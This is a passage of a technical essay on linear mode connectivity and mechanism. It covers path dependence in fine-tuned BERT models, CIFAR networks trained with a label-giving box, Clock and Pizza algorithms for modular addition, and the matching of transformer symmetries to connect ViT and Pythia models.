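The author proposes that long pretraining makes one set of features stand out as the most useful, so every fine-tuning run adopts it. With less pretraining, several sets are about equally useful, and each run adopts one by chance. The author calls the argument speculative and wrote it in about two hours.

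The first premise is only loosely true. Very wide image classifiers can be linearly connected without sharing a mechanism, because their separate solutions lie side by side. Even among the BERT models, cluster position explained less than half of the variation in HANS accuracy.

The RoBERTa results also support the second premise less than the post assumes. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, which did better on HANS than BERT's copies did. But the barriers between the RoBERTa copies were about as large as those between the BERT copies, so they were still not connected, even without BERT's division into two groups. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training objective and settings, so the amount of pretraining may not explain the contrast.

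The post's other evidence for this premise is work in which averaging the weights of fine-tuned RoBERTas succeeded, and an experiment in which later RoBERTa checkpoints were more likely to give connected models. The post notes that the experiment used only one pair of models per condition.

A better test compares checkpoints from a single pretraining run, which share a model design and training objective. When Kwok and colleagues did this with OLMo-1B and MultiBERT, more pretraining sometimes led to higher barriers, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They also note that MultiBERT went through its pretraining data about 100 times. If BERT-like models repeat their data that often, seeing the data only once is not a reason to expect large language models to resemble BERT.

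The conclusion could still be true for a different reason, since long pretraining may make models unstable. But the post's suggested remedy of pretraining closer to convergence loses much of its support, and it could even make fine-tuning less consistent. Kwok and colleagues measured barriers and accuracy, not which shortcuts the models used, so their results do not show whether the fine-tuned models relied on different mechanisms.

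How well a fine-tuned model generalizes may depend more on what it learned in pretraining than on how long it was pretrained. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on facts about the relative positions of cities, varying only the seed. They then fine-tuned each one on a new geometric task using cities from the same region, and tested it on questions that combined regions. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another.

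To separate the effects of chance in pretraining and fine-tuning, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models fourteen times each. The fine-tuning seed made little difference to models that generalised clearly well or clearly badly, but it mattered for borderline ones. This fits the post's idea that the outcome depends on chance when no set of features stands out, but not its assumption that more pretraining makes one stand out. In this small artificial setting, most of the path dependence came from pretraining.

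If fine-tuning is path dependent, a developer cannot infer from the training recipe alone how a particular model will generalise. The post suggests inspecting the finished models, and notes that variety between runs would then help, because some models could pass when others fail. A behavioural test for a known shortcut can need few examples. For an OPT model with 13 billion weights, Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 diagnostic examples were enough to distinguish checkpoints that generalised well from those that did not. But someone has to suspect the shortcut before they can write the examples.

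## Image classifiers trained to rely on different cues

The BERT classifiers adopted different shortcuts by chance, and Juneja and colleagues had to work out afterwards what each group relied on. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) deliberately added an artificial clue to the training images of some networks but not others, so they knew what each network had learned to use. They then looked for low-loss paths between the two kinds of network. They cite the BERT result as supporting evidence from language for their findings.

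### A box that gives away the label

The main dataset is CIFAR-10 with a box of 3 × 3 pixels added to some of the images. The position of the box depends on the class, so a network can learn to tell an aeroplane from a cat by the box alone. Lubana and colleagues call this added feature a cue, and varied the share of training images that contained it. In their version of CIFAR-100, the colour of the box gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second. A third dataset, Dominoes, joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, with one type of clothing for each class of photograph.

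A box is much easier to recognise than an animal, and gradient descent tends to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label. Networks relied on the box alone when nearly all their training images contained it, and ignored it when none did.

Four versions of the test images distinguish these networks. The table gives the accuracy to expect on CIFAR-10 from two extreme cases.

| Test version | What changes | Network that uses only the box | Network that ignores the box |
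|---|---|---|---|
| With cue | Nothing | Near 100% | Its usual accuracy |
| Without cue | The box disappears | About 10% | Its usual accuracy |
| Random cue | The box moves to a random position | About 10% | Its usual accuracy |
| Swapped image | Another photograph replaces the original, and the box still gives the label | Near 100% | About 10% |

A ResNet-18 trained on 2,500 images without boxes shows the pattern in the last column, scoring between 47.4% and 47.5% on the first three versions and 9.7% on the swapped images.

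### Mechanism as a set of invariances

To define a mechanism, Lubana and colleagues assume that separate factors determine each image, such as the object in the photograph and the position of the box. An intervention $A_i$ changes factor $i$ and leaves the others alone. Write $D$ for the original dataset and $D_i$ for the same data with random values of factor $i$. A network with weights $\theta$ is *invariant* to $A_i$ if the change does not raise its loss:

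$$L(D_i;\theta)=L(D;\theta).$$

Let $I(\theta)$ be the set of interventions to which the network with parameters $\theta$ is invariant. Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if $I(\theta_A)=I(\theta_B)$. A network that uses only the box is invariant to a change of photograph, but a network that uses only the photograph is not, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar.

The researchers also argue that testing one factor at a time is enough, because a network that is invariant to two interventions separately must be invariant to both together. Their proof requires the network's answer to stay the same on every possible image, which is stricter than the definition of invariance. Suppose three cues each give the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and a network follows the majority. Randomising any one cue leaves every answer right, so the network counts as invariant to each intervention.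 But if two cues are randomised, both are wrong a quarter of the time, and the network then gives the wrong answer. Testing single factors can therefore miss a network's reliance on several redundant cues.

Two networks are *mechanistically connected* along a path if the path has no barrier on any of the altered datasets. The literal definition also requires both networks to have low loss on all these datasets. No network can do this here, because the photograph determines the correct label when the box is random, and the box determines it when the photograph is swapped. In practice, the researchers plot accuracy along the path for each test version and check whether it changes.

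### Curved paths without a straight one

Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks with and without cues. Both kinds of network do well on training images that contain the box, since one reads the box and the other recognises the photograph. The researchers could therefore search for a path on which the loss on these images stays low. Besides the straight line, they tried quadratic curves:

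$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta_M+t^2\,\theta_B.$$

The two networks determine $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and training adjusts only $\theta_M$ to lower the loss at random points on the curve, much as Garipov and colleagues moved the corner of their bent path.

Quadratic paths of low loss were easy to find in both architectures and on all three datasets, but the straight line always crossed a barrier, even after activation matching. Theory already implied that some low-loss path should exist, because the theorem of Şimşek and colleagues connects all perfect solutions of a network with spare neurons, regardless of how those solutions compute their outputs. The new finding was that a curve as simple as a quadratic is enough.

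No path kept the mechanism the same, because reliance on the box must disappear somewhere between a network that relies on it and one that does not. A curve trained on images with the box had low loss on those images, but its accuracy on the other test versions varied along the curve.

The barrier on the straight line between a network trained with boxes and one trained without them may have little to do with the boxes. Two ResNet-18s trained separately on ordinary CIFAR-10 also have a barrier between them after matching.

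### Fine-tuning on images without the box

Comparing a network with its own fine-tuned copy is a fairer test, because the two share their starting weights and the order of their neurons. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with cues, fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without cues, and examined the straight line between the weights before and after fine-tuning.

With a small or medium learning rate, the line had no barrier on images with the box, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network became invariant to the box. When all the original training images had contained the box, a barrier appeared at every learning rate. In that case, the first network had learned nothing useful about the photographs, so fine-tuning had to produce a new way of classifying them.

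In these experiments, barriers and changes of mechanism occurred together, but the learning rate could have caused both. Larger steps move the weights further, which tends to raise the barrier whether or not the mechanism changes. The networks trained with a cue in every image are better evidence, because they changed mechanism and developed a barrier even at a small learning rate.

The result matters to anyone who hopes to remove an unwanted behavior by fine-tuning on good examples. To study a more realistic case, the researchers trained ResNet-18s on 47,500 images, of which 60% to 90% contained the cue. They then fine-tuned each network in several ways on another 2,500 images without cues. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with 60% cue images, averaged over three seeds. The last row is the researchers' own method.

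| Fine-tuning method | Without cue | With cue | Random cue | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| All layers, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| New last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| New last layer, then all layers | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

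The first two networks were about 76% accurate on clean images, so testing on those images alone would not reveal that they relied on the box. When the box indicated the wrong class, both networks usually chose that class. When the photograph was swapped for another, they still chose the class indicated by the box more than 80% of the time.

Ordinary fine-tuning at the medium learning rate worked better when the cue had been more common in training. Accuracy with a random cue was 23.6% for networks trained with 60% cue images and 49.6% for those trained with 90%, probably because the 90% networks had learned less from the photographs, so fine-tuning had more to change. With the small learning rate, accuracy with a random cue stayed between 15% and 18% regardless of how common the cue had been.

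A large learning rate is a poor remedy because it destroys much of what the network learned before, leaving the network little better than one trained from scratch on the few clean images.

### Fine-tuning towards a barrier

If a barrier goes with a change of mechanism, one way to change a network's mechanism might be to push it across one. *Connectivity-based fine-tuning* attempts this by minimising three terms:

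$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+L_B(\theta)+\tfrac1K L_I(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network being fine-tuned, $\theta_C$ is the original network that relies on the cue, and $K$ is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean images. The barrier term is

$$L_B=\mathbb{E}_t\Big|\,1-L_{\text{cue}}\big((1-t)\theta+t\theta_C\big)\Big|,$$

where $L_{\text{cue}}$ is the loss on images with the cue and $t$ is a random position on the line, most often near the middle. This term pushes the loss between the two networks towards 1. Without a fixed target, training could raise the loss forever.

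The invariance term compares the features in the last hidden layer. For each class, it takes the average features of the cue images and of the clean images, and adds up the squared distances between the two averages:

$$L_I=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\bar z_{k}^{\,\text{cue}}-\bar z_{k}^{\,\text{clean}}\big\|^2.$$

A network can make this small by ignoring the box. If the barrier term were used alone, any different use of the cue would satisfy it, including a harmful one.

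On CIFAR-10, the method largely removed the network's reliance on the cue, as Lubana and colleagues intended. With 60% cue images, accuracy with a random cue was 73.4%, compared with 23.6% for ordinary fine-tuning at the medium learning rate, and was almost the same as accuracy without the cue. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with a random cue rose from 12.8% to 36.4%. Accuracy there was 65.0% with a correct cue and 42.7% without one, so the network kept some of its reliance on the cue.

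The researchers see these results as further support for their claim about barriers, but their own tests with one term removed make that support less clear. This table gives accuracy with a random cue for networks trained on data in which 70% of the images had the cue.

| Images | Ordinary fine-tuning, medium rate | All three terms | No barrier term | No invariance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.7% | 72.3% | 72.1% | 71.3% |
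| CIFAR-100 | 12.3% | 34.7% | 13.7% | 26.0% |
| Dominoes | 42.7% | 59.2% | 65.8% | 24.9% |

The barrier term was essential on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, either extra term alone gave nearly the full improvement on this test, although a network trained without the barrier term still scored higher with a correct box (90%) than without it (75.9%). On Dominoes, accuracy with a random cue was higher without the barrier term.

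The Dominoes networks trained without the invariance term show how a barrier can produce the wrong change. They scored 74.6% on photographs alone, 28.2% when the matching clothing was present, and 24.9% with clothing of a random type. Lubana and colleagues say such networks have become anti-correlated with the cue, but random clothing lowered accuracy just as much as matching clothing, so the presence of any clothing seems to have disrupted classification.

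The barrier term may also work for a simpler reason than the shape of the landscape. It sets a target for the loss at points sampled along the whole line, regardless of the loss at the two ends. Points near the new network influence training most, because a change in $\theta$ moves a point at position $t$ by $1-t$ times that change. The term therefore directly discourages the new network from doing well on images with the cue. The method also trains on the original cue images, whereas competing methods use only the 2,500 clean ones.

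### The conjecture and its converse

Lubana and colleagues' central conjecture is that two solutions must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering neurons. This is equivalent to saying that any two solutions with the same invariances can be joined by a straight low-loss line once their neurons are in the right order.

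Put that way, the claim is very strong. The two hand-built networks in *Git Re-Basin* give the same output everywhere on their square of inputs, so they share every invariance there, but no reordering of their units makes them linearly connected. The version of the conjecture that allows only reordering is therefore false for arbitrary solutions. It could still hold for the solutions that SGD finds, which the researchers mainly have in mind, but limiting it to those would make it as hard to refute as Entezari and colleagues' conjecture.

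The researchers say they can prove their claim in a simplified setting, a network with one hidden layer of $N$ ReLU neurons whose outgoing weights all equal $1/N$:

$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x).$$

Their argument starts by asking when two such networks that both fit the training data perfectly can have a straight line of zero loss between them. For a given example, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the values of neuron $i$ before the ReLU in the two networks. Whatever these values are,

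$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{a_i+b_i}{2}\Big)\le\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i)}{2},$$

and the two sides differ exactly when $a_i$ and $b_i$ have opposite signs. With $a_i=2$ and $b_i=-2$, for instance, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. If even one neuron has opposite signs in the two networks, the output at the midpoint is too low. A straight connection therefore requires an order in which matched neurons switch on for the same examples.

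The next step is to show that networks relying on features of different complexity cannot meet this condition. A feature of complexity 0 separates the two classes with a single threshold, while at complexity 4 the classes alternate across five bands of the feature's values. The proof assumes that each neuron switches on for a share $1/(2K)$ of the inputs, where $K$ is now the complexity of the feature. The argument is loose here because $1/(2K)$ is undefined at $K=0$.

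Experiments with 512 hidden neurons support the result better than this part of the proof does. Networks that used the simple feature could not be connected to networks that used the complex one, even after their neurons were reordered, but two networks that both used the complex feature could be connected after reordering. The image experiments lacked this second comparison, which shows that matching works here when the mechanism is the same.

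However, the theorem is the converse of the conjecture. It shows that models with different mechanisms have no straight connection, which does not prove that models without a straight connection have different mechanisms.

Nor does a straight connection imply a shared mechanism in general. Suppose the inputs have two features, and in the training data both always equal the right answer, so $x_1=x_2=y$. A linear model with weights $(1,0)$ uses only the first feature, and one with weights $(0,1)$ uses only the second. Every mixture of the two fits the training data perfectly:

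$$(1-\lambda)x_1+\lambda x_2=(1-\lambda)y+\lambda y=y.$$

The loss is zero along the whole line, but on the input $(1,-1)$ the two models output 1 and −1, and the midpoint outputs 0.

A search for barriers on diagnostic data would not reveal the difference either. Suppose each feature is independently 1 or −1 at random, and the right answer is $x_1$. The mixture is then wrong by $\lambda(x_2-x_1)$, and its average squared error is $2\lambda^2$. This rises smoothly from 0 to 2 and never exceeds a straight line between those values, so there is no barrier. A developer can tell the models apart by their losses at the two ends, without testing any mixture between them.

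Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions but expect them to be rare in practice. They argue that if several features are equally simple, gradient descent will learn to use all of them. In the linear model, for example, gradient descent starting from weights $(0,0)$ changes both weights by the same amount at every step and ends at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Training first on data in which only $x_1$ predicts the answer could instead produce weights $(1,0)$. Models from different developers, or from different stages of a project, may well have been trained on different data, so we cannot rely on this argument when comparing them. Very wide networks may be another exception, because their separate solutions can coexist without interfering.

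The abstract of *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* says the work demonstrates the link between barriers and different mechanisms. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) more cautiously call the link a conjecture in the learning dynamics chapter of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety. Discussing experiments that branch a training run, they say that a barrier between two checkpoints suggests that the mechanisms differ, but the absence of a barrier does not guarantee that they are the same.

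The linear example confirms the second half of that reading, but how far the first half holds depends on the networks. A barrier between copies that share a starting point, as in the fine-tuning experiments, is more informative than one between separate runs.

### Shared invariances and different circuits

Two networks can have the same invariances and still work differently inside. Comparing invariances can miss these differences partly because the result depends on which interventions someone thinks to try. The box experiments change only the box and the photograph as a whole, so a network that recognises aeroplanes by their wings and one that recognises them by the blue sky behind them would count as mechanistically similar. Adding an intervention on the background would separate them.

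Other differences between networks would remain whichever inputs were chosen. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. They used 59 numbers instead of 12, so there are only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. Networks can answer all of them correctly and still use different algorithms, according to the researchers.

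Both of the main algorithms place the numbers around a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 lies at 300° and 3 lies at 90°. The *Clock* algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. This requires the network to multiply the coordinates of the two points. The *Pizza* algorithm averages the points instead. If they lie at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, their average is

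$$\cos\Big(\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\Big)\cdot\Big(\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Big).$$

For 10 and 3, this point lies in the direction 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 30° again. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different arrangements. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly, and with three circles it answered 91.4% correctly.

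Two measurements distinguish the two algorithms. In a Pizza network, the score of the right answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle. *Distance irrelevance* runs from 0, when this distance explains all the variation in the score, to 1, when it explains none. It was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly small changes to the two inputs' representations affect the output. It was 99.37% for the Pizza network and 33.36% for the Clock network.

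Both networks answer every possible pair correctly, so no change to the inputs can make one fail where the other succeeds, and they have the same invariances when judged by their outputs. The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how strongly it could use attention, and some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Only about a third of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles.

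A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), disputes that these are different algorithms. It argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same abstract procedure in different ways, and compares that procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network combines the sets.

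Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the two types of network differ even at a lower level. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type, and examined groups of first-layer neurons together. In both networks, the values of these neurons formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. The strongest responses in both also came from pairs of nearby numbers, although dependence on distance was supposed to distinguish Pizza networks. By the original measurements, the two networks' outputs still differ in degree, so the disagreement is partly about how large a difference must be to count as a separate algorithm.

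The same ambiguity arises within a single training run. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that the components carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. Judged strictly by its components, such a network has changed its mechanism, even though its algorithm is the same.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, therefore make the level of description part of the definition. They note that one circuit can fit several algorithmic descriptions, and that many circuits can implement the same algorithm. They define two descriptions as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test whether two networks share an algorithm, they create variants of each by altering components that do not matter for the task. They then check whether the internal representations of one network's variants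 are any closer to each other than to those of the other network's variants. If they are not, the two networks probably share an algorithm. Their score for this, congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

They tested the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the method also detected how closely two algorithms were related.

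The method also gave sensible results on real language models. Earlier research had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models use different circuits to work out who received something in a sentence such as "John gave the drink to". Average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other and 0.13 between them. Unlike diagnostic data, this comparison does not require guessing which shortcut a model might be using. It requires knowing which components matter for the task, and here Sun and Toneva could use circuits that other researchers had already mapped.

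## Transformers pretrained from scratch

Reordering neurons connects many pairs of independently trained image classifiers but leaves large barriers between transformers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) searched a wider set of function-preserving changes and reported the first straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained transformers. In 2026 other researchers applied this approach to language models with about 7 billion weights. A wider search also weakens the evidence that the runs reached the same solution, because it allows far more ways to produce a low barrier.

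### Symmetries of a transformer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, which is a piece of text or a patch of an image. These lists form a table $X$ with one row per token, known as the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes an update and adds it back:

$$X_{\ell+1}=X_\ell+F_\ell\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(X_\ell)\big).$$

RMSNorm rescales each row to a standard length. Many transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the row's mean and applies learned scales and offsets. These extra steps can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices without changing the function the network computes.

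The layers are of two kinds. Feed-forward layers are ordinary hidden layers applied to each token separately, so their neurons can change places as in any other network. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each has several heads, and head $i$ computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}\,(XW_{K,i})^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)XW_{V,i}W_{O,i},$$

where $d_h$ is the number of columns in $W_{Q,i}$. The softmax turns scores into shares, which determine how much each token takes from every other token. The product $W_{V,i}W_{O,i}$ determines what it takes.

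Three further changes leave the network's function the same. The first is *reordering heads*. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the heads can be in any order as long as each head's four matrices move together.

The second is an *invertible change inside a head*. For any invertible matrices $M$ and $N$, one can set

$$W'_Q=W_QM,\quad W'_K=W_K(M^{-1})^\top,\quad W'_V=W_VN,\quad W'_O=N^{-1}W_O.$$

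The head depends only on the products $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$, and in each product the new matrix meets its inverse and cancels.

The third is a *rotation of the residual stream*. Let $G$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection. Because $G$ preserves lengths, $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(XG)=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(X)\,G$. If we replace every matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to the stream with $W_{\text{out}}G$, and every matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from it with $G^\top W_{\text{in}}$, the rotation cancels because $GG^\top=I$. All layers must use the same $G$ because they share one stream.

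An ordinary hidden layer does not allow such rotations, because its nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. For example, rotating the vector $(3,4)$ by 90° gives $(-4,3)$. ReLU leaves the first vector unchanged but turns the second into $(0,3)$, so rotating back no longer recovers $(3,4)$. RMSNorm scales a vector by a factor that depends only on its length, which is 5 in both cases, so the rotation can still be undone. Two transformers can therefore store the same information along different directions of the residual stream, and no reordering of the stream's entries will make those directions match.

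Like reordering, these changes can create a loss barrier between two networks that compute the same function. For instance, $G=-I$ flips the sign of every weight that reads from or writes to the residual stream, so these weights are all zero at the midpoint between the two networks.

### What position encodings rule out

Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked out how the two most common ways of doing this affect the symmetries. Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed vector to each token before attention, which leaves the symmetries as they were. Rotary encoding, common in recent language models, turns the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The score between the tokens at positions $m$ and $n$ becomes

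$$x_m\,W_Q\,R_{m-n}\,W_K^\top\,x_n^\top,$$

where $R_{m-n}$ rotates the head's dimensions in pairs, each pair at its own rate. Now $M$ and its inverse have $R_{m-n}$ between them, and they cancel only if $M$ commutes with it. That restricts $M$ to rotating and scaling each pair separately. In a head of dimension 64, the choice of $M$ falls from 4,096 free numbers to 64. The value–output product keeps its full freedom.

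Tran and colleagues also prove that the list is complete for a single attention layer. If two such layers compute the same function, some combination of these changes turns one into the other, except at exceptional weight settings, such as when two heads have identical scores. No one has proved this for a whole transformer, which may have other symmetries, so a search over the known ones might not cover all of them.

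In their experiments, they replaced the first attention layer of small trained transformers with random weights, retrained only that layer from different seeds, and matched the retrained layers without using data. Reordering the heads alone left most of the loss barrier (62 to 91%). Aligning the insides of the heads as well left about 7 to 12%.

Networks that differ in only one layer share most of their weights, so they resemble copies split from one run. When Tran and colleagues retrained all the attention and feed-forward layers, they found connectivity only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text collections, barriers remained for every head order and seed they tried. Their matching did not rotate the residual stream, so a better match may exist.

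### Small vision transformers and GPT-2 models

Theus and colleagues' method, *learned matching*, changes network B and leaves network A fixed:

1. Use weight matching to find an initial order for the heads and feed-forward neurons, and an initial rotation of the residual stream.
2. Mix A with the transformed B, giving A a random share between 40% and 60%.
3. Compute the mixed network's loss on a batch of training data, and adjust the transformation to lower it.
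4. Replace the result with the nearest valid reordering or rotation, and repeat from step 2.

The vision transformers had six layers, eight heads and a 256-dimensional residual stream, for a total of roughly 3 million weights. Theus and colleagues trained them from four seeds on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also trained two GPT-2-style language models on BookCorpus. Each had six layers, a 512-dimensional residual stream and roughly 45 million weights, more than half of them in the token embeddings. The table gives the barriers in test loss.

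| Matching method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, stream reordered but not rotated | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, full method | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The barrier disappeared for the vision transformers but not for the language models. Language model loss is easier to interpret as perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between. A barrier of 0.41 in the loss multiplies perplexity by 1.5.

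Weight matching alone removed nearly four fifths of the barrier on CIFAR-10. Learning then left the reorderings from weight matching almost unchanged and mainly adjusted the rotation, by angles mostly under 45°. For these small networks, most of the correspondence could be found from the weights alone, without data. When learning started without weight matching, a positive barrier remained after 15 epochs.

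### Public models with up to 7 billion weights

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied learned matching to models that other groups had already trained and released. They learn a transformation for each network, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, and minimise the loss at random points on

$$\lambda\,\pi_A(\theta_A)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_B(\theta_B),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

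The search keeps the permutations found by weight matching and adjusts the rotation and overall scale of the residual stream and the invertible transformations inside each head.

The vision models are three sizes of ViT, a standard vision transformer, tested on ImageNet. Most of the language models belong to the suite introduced in *Pythia* (2023), which has two versions of each size, one trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and one trained on the Pile with duplicates removed. Li and Shen matched the two versions using WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The next table compares the barriers from their method with those from earlier methods.

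| Model | No matching | Weight matching | Learned matching, 2025 version | Improved, one network transformed | Improved, both networks transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 6.58 | 6.58 | 2.18 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| ViT-B | 6.57 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| ViT-L | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
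| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Matching raised the lowest accuracy on the line between the two ViT-L models from about 0.1%, the rate of random guessing among a thousand classes, to 69.4%. The models themselves scored 85.8% and 83.0%, so the worst point on the line was still about 15 percentage points below their average.

Removing parts of the method shows which symmetries mattered most.

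| Version of the method | Barrier, ViT-B | Barrier, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| No query–key changes | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| No value–output changes | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| Neither | 1.48 | 0.37 |

Transforming both networks adds no possibilities beyond transforming one. If the learned rotations are $G_A$ and $G_B$, rotating only network B by $G_BG_A^\top$ gives a line of networks with exactly the same functions, and Li and Shen prove the same for the other changes. The lower barrier from transforming both must therefore come from an easier search. Similarly, restricting the changes inside ViT-B's heads to rotations gave a barrier of 0.88, while learning unrestricted matrices directly gave 0.97, even though these include rotations. So some of the remaining barriers may come from imperfect optimisation.

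### Dips beside the ridge

For the language models, the barrier understates how much the loss varies along the line. The table shows perplexity on WikiText at the endpoints, a tenth of the way in from each, and at the worst point. HF-1.8B is a pair of 1.8-billion-parameter models from Hugging Face, and OLMo-7B is a pair from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Endpoints | A tenth of the way in | Worst point | Barrier | Rise from the dips |
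|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 71.3 and 64.7 | 45.4 and 47.8 | 82.5 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-1B | 17.7 and 17.6 | 13.0 and 13.1 | 22.3 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 13.2 and 13.0 | 9.7 and 9.8 | 15.7 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| HF-1.8B | 15.7 and 15.0 | 11.7 and 11.9 | 26.7 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-7B | 10.8 and 11.6 | 9.8 and 10.1 | 51.8 | 1.53 | 1.65 |

Perplexity falls sharply just inside each end of the path, then rises to a peak in the middle. The last column, which I calculated from the perplexities, gives the height of the peak in loss above a straight line between the two low points, a measure modelled on Juneja and colleagues' convexity gap. For Pythia-160M, which Li and Shen present as nearly barrier-free, this height is about three times the ordinary barrier. For OLMo-7B, perplexity more than quadruples even by the ordinary measure, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's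 summary that billion-parameter models have only small barriers.

The dips probably come from the search. A network 90% of the way to A is mostly A's weights, with a small contribution from the transformed B, and the search can adjust that contribution to suit WikiText, much as fine-tuning would. The vision models support this explanation, because they had already trained on ImageNet, the data used for matching, and ViT-L's accuracy a tenth of the way along the path was almost the same as at the endpoint.

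Li and Shen also tested the mixed Pythia networks on three sets of multiple-choice questions. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original 1-billion-weight model scored 83.9% and the mixed one 64.4%. On ARC-Easy, another science test, the score fell from 56.7% to 37.2%, where guessing would give about 25%. The mixed networks therefore lost some of the endpoints' abilities even though the barrier on WikiText was low. Li and Shen suggest that matching on more text might preserve more of these abilities.

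### How much the low barriers prove

The transformations do not change either endpoint's outputs, so the search cannot make the endpoints behave more alike. It can only improve the networks between them, and it has many free parameters with which to do so. In Pythia-160M, a rotation of the 768-dimensional residual stream has about 295,000, and the value–output changes in the 144 heads add about 590,000. The search tuned these on about 410 million tokens of text.

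Straight-through matching, which searches for a permutation that minimises the loss, gave Ito and colleagues' image classifiers low barriers without aligning the networks' strong directions. The same could happen with these transformers. There is more reason to suspect it in the larger models, where nearly all the measured improvement came from minimising the loss. Weight matching removed most of the barrier between Theus and colleagues' networks but almost none between Li and Shen's, and it slightly raised the barrier for two Pythia sizes.

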